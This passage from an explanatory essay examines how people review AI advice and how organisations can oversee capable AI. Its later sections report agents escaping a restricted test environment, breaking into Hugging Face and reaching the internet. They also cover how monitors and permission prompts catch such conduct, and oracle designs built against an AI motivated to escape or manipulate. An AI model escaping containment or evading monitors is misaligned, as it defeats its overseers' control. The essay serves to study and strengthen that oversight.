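The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, the final decision is right about 83% of the time, better than either alone, and 38% of cases need a second person. But if the AI is right 95% of the time, the final decision with the same people is right 89% of the time, worse than the AI alone.

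Berger and colleagues tested the method on ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 human decisions on matters such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest. The method beat ordinary AI advice in all ten, by an average of about 4.5 percentage points. The table shows how often each approach reached the right answer when the first person and the AI disagreed.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
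| The same person decides after seeing the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| A second person decides without seeing it | 71% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their first answer, whether or not the AI was right. Since the AI was right in 77% of cases, this did more harm than good. The second person did worse when the AI was wrong because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too, so the judgments were not truly independent. On the cases the AI got wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice, which makes it the worse design for an organisation that mainly wants people to catch the AI's mistakes.

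The method also needs more staff, since a second person is required in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues combined judgments that people had already made, so nobody in the study worked under the arrangement. In a real office, the second person would know that the AI and a colleague had disagreed, unless a manager mixed in some undisputed cases. Reviewers would also lose some freedom to depart from the AI's output, since they could not overrule it without a colleague's agreement, even when certain it was wrong.

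### Counting the same evidence twice

People who do see the AI's output can misjudge a case even if they trust the output the right amount, because they may not realise that it rests on evidence they already have. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and Loomis's judge may have made it with the COMPAS scores.

Suppose 20% of a doctor's patients have a certain disease, so the odds of illness are 1 to 4 (all figures are invented). A patient's blood test is positive, which is four times as likely in someone who is ill as in someone who isn't. This raises the odds to 1 to 1, and the doctor puts the risk at 50%. An AI has used the same blood test and a scan that the doctor hasn't seen. The scan result is half as likely in someone who is ill, which lowers the odds to 1 to 2, so the AI's estimate is 33%.

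The AI's 33% takes all the evidence into account, so the doctor should adopt it. But a doctor who mistakes the AI for an independent source will take 33%, which is higher than the usual 20%, as a sign that the AI has found new evidence of illness. Odds of 1 to 2 are twice the usual 1 to 4, so the doctor doubles their own odds of 1 to 1 and arrives at 2 to 1, or 67%. The doctor has counted the blood test twice, and is now more worried than before even though the scan was reassuring.

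Many people would average 50% and 33% instead, which does less damage. A flag makes the mistake easier to make, because a doctor who sees only "above-average risk" can't tell that the AI's estimate is lower than their own.

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) work out when the harm from ignoring the overlap between a person's evidence and the AI's outweighs the value of the AI's advice. If the overlap is small, advice helps even someone who ignores it. With a moderate overlap, a weak AI's advice makes decisions worse and is better withheld until the AI improves. With a high overlap, whichever of the two is more accurate should always decide alone. These mathematical results assume people ignore the overlap completely, so the real danger is probably smaller.

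### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

A person who can see which facts matter is less likely to count one of them twice. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies an algorithm that picks a few facts from a long file and gives no score or recommendation. A loan officer might see that an applicant missed two payments last year and started a new job in March. The officer can check both facts, combine them with anything learned in an interview and cite them as reasons, which a score alone doesn't allow.

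The choice of facts also carries information. If the algorithm always picks the most unusual facts, an officer who sees nothing about debts can infer that the applicant's debts are ordinary. A naive reader responds only to the facts on the screen. Guo and Spiess prove that a selection designed for readers who draw such inferences can do arbitrarily badly with naive ones. They recommend designing for naive readers, which also makes the best selection much easier to compute.

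In a simulation using data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul, an algorithm that chose up to ten facts separately for each home cut readers' losses by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. Ten well-chosen facts also worked better than all 43 facts other than the price, because the algorithm could leave out true information that would have misled the reader.

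That result should also make designers cautious, because an algorithm that selects facts for their effect on the reader's conclusion is steering the reader, much as a bank does when it coarsens a score. Guo and Spiess assume that the designer and the reader want the same thing, and acknowledge that a designer with other aims could deceive the reader by leaving out the most important facts. No people took part in their study. In the earlier experiment with hotel reviews, highlighted words alone helped people only slightly.

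### Withholding advice in selected cases

Advice can distort a decision even when the person understands it perfectly. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) argues that this happens because a mistake is worse for the decision-maker if it goes against advice. If a judge releases someone against a recommendation to detain and that person commits a new crime, the judge may face an inquiry that a colleague who erred by following the same tool would avoid.

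Let c_D be the cost of detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble, c_R the cost of releasing someone who offends, and B the extra blame for doing so against advice. Without a recommendation to detain, the judge releases a defendant if the probability of an offence is at most

c_D / (c_D + c_R),

which is Elkan's formula again. With the recommendation, the limit falls to

c_D / (c_D + c_R + B).

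If all three costs are equal, the risk above which the judge detains a defendant drops from 50% to 33%. Suppose the judge has weighed everything, including the recommendation, and puts the risk at 40%. The judge should release the defendant but will detain them to avoid the blame, so what the judge learned in court makes no difference. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that losing this information can do enough harm to make advice worse than no advice.

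Institutions can add to B without meaning to, as the Home Office may have done by having managers review visa decisions that went against the colour rating.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest recommending the distorting option less often, or letting the tool answer "don't know". If the tool shows scores, it can hide those close to the threshold. These scores are weak evidence about which choice is better, but they can still expose the judge to blame. Hiding them removes a distortion and loses little information, while clear scores stay visible in full detail. The remedy works only if a missing score doesn't itself suggest a decision. If judges learn that the tool withholds scores mainly for dangerous defendants, they will treat a missing score as a warning.

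### Two tests of withholding

In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) tested selective advice in a hiring game with 1,083 people. Each person made hiring decisions about 25 imaginary applicants. Participants knew the role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm knew only the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. An algorithm acting alone could get at most 76% of decisions right.

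| Advice | Correct decisions | Recommendations overridden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| The algorithm's best decision for every applicant | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| The same approach, but silent when unsure | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Best decision for sales and communications applicants only | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| The same approach, but silent when unsure | 80.1% | 28.2% |

Silence improved on the standard advice, but the largest gain came from an algorithm that always gave a recommendation and left engineers out when working out what to recommend, on the assumption that people would handle those applicants themselves. Its advice about engineers was sometimes wrong, and participants often overrode it correctly. Adding silence to this algorithm brought no further benefit, although a perfectly rational participant would have made only one mistake in 25 with the combination. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect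 that the more complicated rule confused people.

The game did not test the theory about blame, because participants lost nothing extra by going against advice. Participants also received an explanation of exactly how the algorithm worked, which few judges or recruiters get.

A designer can also measure where advice helps without knowing why. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, estimate for each kind of case

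value of showing the advice = people's error rate without it − their error rate with it.

Their system shows the advice only where this value is positive, starting with the highest values if it may show only a limited number. Nobody can judge the same case afresh twice, so some people judge it with advice and others without, and the system learns from the difference.

In past decisions about fraudulent emails, people were right about 79% of the time without AI advice and 76% with it. Showing advice on up to 30% of the emails, chosen by the system, would have raised accuracy to about 81%. A simpler rule, which showed advice when a classifier was uncertain, never beat showing no advice. Advice may not help people with the hard cases that this rule selects.

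Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two live studies with 545 people, comparing advice shown when the system chose with advice shown when participants asked for it. With blurry images, participants answered 80% correctly when the system chose and 77% when they chose themselves. With emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants followed 96% of the email advice they asked for but only 85% of the email advice they hadn't asked for. Neither study included a group that always or never saw advice, so the evidence that showing advice selectively works better than either comes from the recorded decisions.

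### What an override rate hides

None of these designs is reliable enough for an organisation to adopt it and assume that its staff are judging for themselves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found only 22 studies that objectively measured whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Attempts to make people better at this succeeded in seven studies, made them worse in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, so an organisation needs evidence about its own staff.

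The override rate is usually the easiest figure to obtain, but very different reviewers can produce the same rate. For example, two offices could each handle 1,000 cases and override the tool in 5% of them.

| | Good tool, attentive reviewer | Poor tool, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are right | 960 | 800 |
| Outputs that are wrong | 40 | 200 |
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Overrides that fix a wrong output | 36 | 10 |
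| Overrides that spoil a right output | 14 | 40 |
| Final decisions that are right | 982 | 770 |
| Share of wrong outputs caught | 90% | 5% |

The second reviewer overrides at random, but a manager who saw only the override rate could not tell the two offices apart.

A higher override rate is no more informative than a lower one. In the hiring game, participants who received the algorithm's best decision for every applicant overrode about one recommendation in five, but their good and bad overrides cancelled out, so they were no more accurate than if they had followed every recommendation. Participants who received the most successful form of advice overrode it more often and did better than the algorithm.

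Agreement rates have the same weakness. If a person and an AI each answer 80% of yes/no questions correctly, and their errors are independent, they will agree on 68% of the questions without either influencing the other.

### Finding out whether judgment survives

One direct test is to hide the AI's output in a random share of cases and compare the decisions, as Dane County did with its printout. If staff are right about 80% of the time without the output, an organisation needs roughly 900 cases in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise to 85%. The comparison shows whether the output improves accuracy, but accuracy can rise just because staff copy a good tool without thinking.

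If hiding the AI's output is unacceptable, the organisation can compare similar cases just above and just below the threshold for a flag, as researchers did with Wikipedia edits. This needs only stored scores and decisions. It measures how strongly the flag influences people's decisions on cases near the threshold, but not whether they were right to follow it.

Planted errors test attention more directly. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility before the wrong ones appeared. An employer could plant errors in closed cases whose answers it knows, or stop the planted cases before any decision takes effect. If reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 75%, give or take 11 percentage points. The errors should resemble the tool's real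 mistakes and be about as rare, which makes the test slow. At one planted error per 100 cases, 60 errors take 6,000 cases. The employer must also check how reviewers treat correct outputs, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error.

All these tests can miss the cases that nobody opens, so the organisation should also send reviewers a random sample of unflagged cases, mixed with flagged ones and without labels showing which are which. Even if reviewers find no true cases in the unflagged sample, some may remain among the cases they didn't check. If they checked 500 of the 7,860 unflagged cases in the earlier example and found no true ones, the rest could still plausibly include more than 40.

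Finally, someone has to check whether the overrides were right. Sometimes the outcome shows this, as when a borrower repays. When it can't, as with a defendant who stays in jail, independent reviewers can judge a sample of cases without seeing the tool's output or the first decision. As with hospital alerts, the organisation needs separate figures for wrong outputs and right ones. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who at first disagreed with the AI were only slightly more likely to stick to their view when the AI was wrong (80% of cases) than when it was right (66%).

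The sample should include decisions where people agreed with the tool as well as those where they overrode it. If it includes only overrides, the test will add to the pressure to conform that it was supposed to measure.

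## Can coarse outputs keep people in charge of highly capable AI?

A radiologist can check an AI's flag against the scan. But people who oversee AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, often have little time to check, and the agent's work sometimes goes beyond their expertise. Even so, developers supervise agents with flags and yes/no prompts, and some researchers propose limiting very capable systems to short answers or probabilities.

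### Flags on an agent's conduct

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a restricted test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company has since expanded the software that monitors its agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers of monitoring, followed by a human response. According to Webindia123's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (2026), probes examine patterns in a model's internal activity, AI reviewers assess its conversations and use of tools, and investigative agents analyse transcripts and system records.

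Staff see only the interactions that look problematic. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that an earlier version of the monitoring produced about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months from tens of millions of agent runs, and none at the highest severity. Many of the alerts came from deliberate internal tests. A small team could properly examine every alert at that rate, about seven a day, but OpenAI now monitors more of its systems and the number may have changed.

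Knowing what the monitoring misses is much harder, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet measure this confidently in ordinary use. Random checks of unflagged runs would rarely find serious misconduct if it occurred in, say, only one in 100,000.

OpenAI therefore also tests the monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. In a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, the upgraded system would have alerted staff about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is encouraging, but catching a known incident is easier than catching a new one. The monitoring has also caught one live incident. In September, a model in an environment meant to be isolated found a way onto the internet. The monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training.

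A flag suits this kind of problem because people can check system records to see whether a model reached the internet, without trusting the monitor's verdict. OpenAI's outside customers have less information. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, explains that an alert arrives as an identification number, which the customer uses to look up the affected request and a category of concern. The alert may also give a reason, but this only describes the category. The guide warns that a flag doesn't prove the agent disobeyed its instructions, and that the action may already be complete.

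Customers know what they wanted the agent to do, so if they have kept good records, they can compare its actions with the intended work. Without records, they have little more than the name of a category.

### Asking permission first

A permission prompt lets a person stop an action before it happens. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval before every command and file change. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* took an earlier figure of 93% as a sign that human review was not working as designed. But an approval rate, like an override rate, doesn't by itself show how well people review, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

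Anthropic has stronger evidence from an experiment with planted errors. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with those of a classifier that automatically decides whether to block a command.

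| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for the testers. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943, because the testers caught just six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed.

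The usual explanation is approval fatigue, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Consistent with this, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But 17% is already very low, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, and people protecting their own work might be more careful.

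Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this test, which a designer needs to know. Anthropic did examine sessions from real use that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose which method to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

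Anthropic responded by taking most of these decisions away from people. It introduced the classifier as an option in March 2026, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and made it the default for individual and team subscribers in August. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that work longer without interruption, but users were already starting a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off.

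Both companies still recommend human approval for consequential actions. People might pay more attention if they saw fewer prompts, although the low catch rate early in sessions is a reason for doubt. More encouragingly, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Plans may need correcting more often than commands do, so the two rejection rates don't prove that people read plans more carefully. But users can judge a plan by whether it matches what they want done, while judging a command may take technical knowledge they lack.

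### Limiting a powerful system to short answers

A more radical proposal is to let a powerful AI answer questions but not act. Researchers call such a system an oracle. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume the worst case, in which the AI is arbitrarily intelligent, is motivated to escape, and could give at least one answer that would lead people to release it. Their "low-bandwidth oracle" can choose only from a list of answers that people believe to be safe. At the extreme, it can answer only yes or no, which leaves it almost no room to trick or persuade anyone.

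Short answers can still have a great deal of influence. Suppose a drug company has about a million candidate molecules and asks an AI, again and again, whether the best one is in the first half of those remaining. Each answer halves the list, and

2²⁰ = 1,048,576,

so 20 answers are enough to pick a single molecule. The AI has given no argument, yet it has determined which drug the company develops. Three scores from 1 to 100 carry almost as much information, since they have a million possible combinations. Brevity therefore limits persuasion more than influence. The company does keep some control, because the AI can select only a molecule that was on the original list.

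Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise a related danger in combining answers. Suppose people are confident that any message of five yes/no digits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so they need ten digits. They might ask two oracles for five digits each, but the two halves, each safe alone, could together form a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose verifying each part before asking for the next, and rewarding the AI for one answer at a time so that it has no reason to plan across several. In the drug example, people would have to confirm that the best molecule was in the chosen half, which could be as hard as finding it.

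A short answer can also cause the outcome it predicts. In a simulation by Armstrong and O'Rourke, an AI forecasts companies' profits and investors react to the forecasts. A company's profit is 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6, a forecast of 6 raises its profit to 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 comes true (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5), so an AI rewarded for accurate public forecasts would have reason to inflate them.

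Their other design, the "counterfactual oracle", removes that incentive. Occasionally, the system hides an answer from everyone and scores it automatically once the outcome is known. The AI receives

reward = I × accuracy score,

where I is 1 if the answer stayed hidden and 0 if people saw it. The AI gains nothing by influencing readers, so it does best to forecast what would happen if nobody read the forecast, which here is 6. In the simulation, the error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but the public ones remained wrong because investors still reacted to them. The design also works only for questions that a machine can score later. For warnings, being wrong can be an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want the prediction to prove false, because they hope to prevent what it describes.

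*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) repeats an older objection that isolating an oracle gives little assurance of safety if its aims conflict with those of its users. Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs partly meet this objection, since one restricts the oracle's means of manipulation and the other removes its motive. They don't address the paper's further objection that access to an oracle is itself a source of power. For example, an AI that reliably named the best-performing share each week would make its owner very rich, even if it gave only one-word answers.

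### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues would remove the AI's goals as well as its ability to act. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose a system called Scientist AI, which would form theories to explain data and answer questions with probabilities. It could help human researchers, including those working on AI safety, and act as a guardrail for AI agents by blocking an action if the estimated probability of harm was too high.

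An AI system with no stake in the outcome would have no reason to distort its answers. That would be an advantage over confining an AI that would escape if it could, and it wouldn't depend on keeping answers short. But people would need evidence that training had produced a system without goals, and even then its forecasts could be wrong.

Errors in the estimates would be especially hard to detect where the stakes are highest. If a harmful action is 10,000 times as bad as needlessly blocking a safe one, the threshold under Elkan's formula is about 0.01%. About one in 10,000 actions rated at that level should be harmful. Testing the estimates would therefore take tens of thousands of comparable cases, which nobody can collect for a catastrophe that has never happened.

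Another objection is that companies build agents to get work done, so a system that only answers questions won't satisfy them. Bengio and colleagues answer this with the guardrail, which is meant for agents that companies build despite the risks. But it would have to assess actions far faster than people can review them. People would then define harm and set the threshold, while the software would decide on each action, much as Claude Code's classifier does.

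### When the reviewer can't judge the work

These arrangements all weaken when the reviewer can't evaluate the AI's output. Someone who can't read code, and has no other information about the software, can't tell which of an AI's "safe" verdicts are wrong. Their overrides would be no better than random, and if the AI is usually right, they would mostly reject safe software.

Such a reviewer has no residual information, so when the AI gives only a verdict, the reviewer can sensibly either trust it whenever the expected benefit outweighs the risk or refuse to use it. People can make that choice seriously, based on the AI's record and the harm a mistake could do, but they are judging the AI as a whole, and looking at each verdict separately doesn't help them. In the updated fact-checking estimate, people already lowered the accuracy of a strong model by overriding it too often.

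A longer explanation may not help, because a reviewer who can't evaluate the code may not be able to evaluate the explanation either. The reviewer needs a way to check whether the answer is right without relying on the AI.

### Answers that people can check

Some answers come with such a test. If someone asks whether 3,599 is a prime number and an AI replies "no", they must trust it or work it out themselves. If it replies "59 × 61", they can check the answer by multiplying the two numbers. The second answer is barely longer, but they can rely on it without trusting the AI.

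Machine-checked proofs extend this to problems far too hard for most people. The AI writes a proof in a formal language, and a separate, much simpler program confirms that every step follows from the rules. The proof may run to millions of lines that nobody reads, which is the opposite of a coarse output, but it protects people from persuasion better than a one-word answer does because eloquence has no effect on the checking program. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) proposed studying mathematical oracles partly to learn how to build safer general ones, but warned that even specialised oracles can pose risks.

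People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. A proof can show that a payment program never sends more money than the account holds, but the program could still send money to the wrong person if nobody wrote a rule against that. A one-page specification is much easier to read than the whole program, and people can check it against their own aims, as they can with Claude Code's plans.

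Most decisions that courts, hospitals and employers make can't be formally proved correct. No calculation can establish that a defendant will return to court, for example. Experiments can sometimes take the place of proof. The drug company doesn't need to understand why 20 answers led to a particular molecule if it then tests the molecule in the laboratory and in patients, and is prepared to abandon it. Those tests may take years, while the AI can suggest another molecule in minutes, so the company has to choose which suggestions to test. If it leaves that choice to the AI too, the tests can still expose a bad drug, but they can't show whether an untested molecule would have been better.
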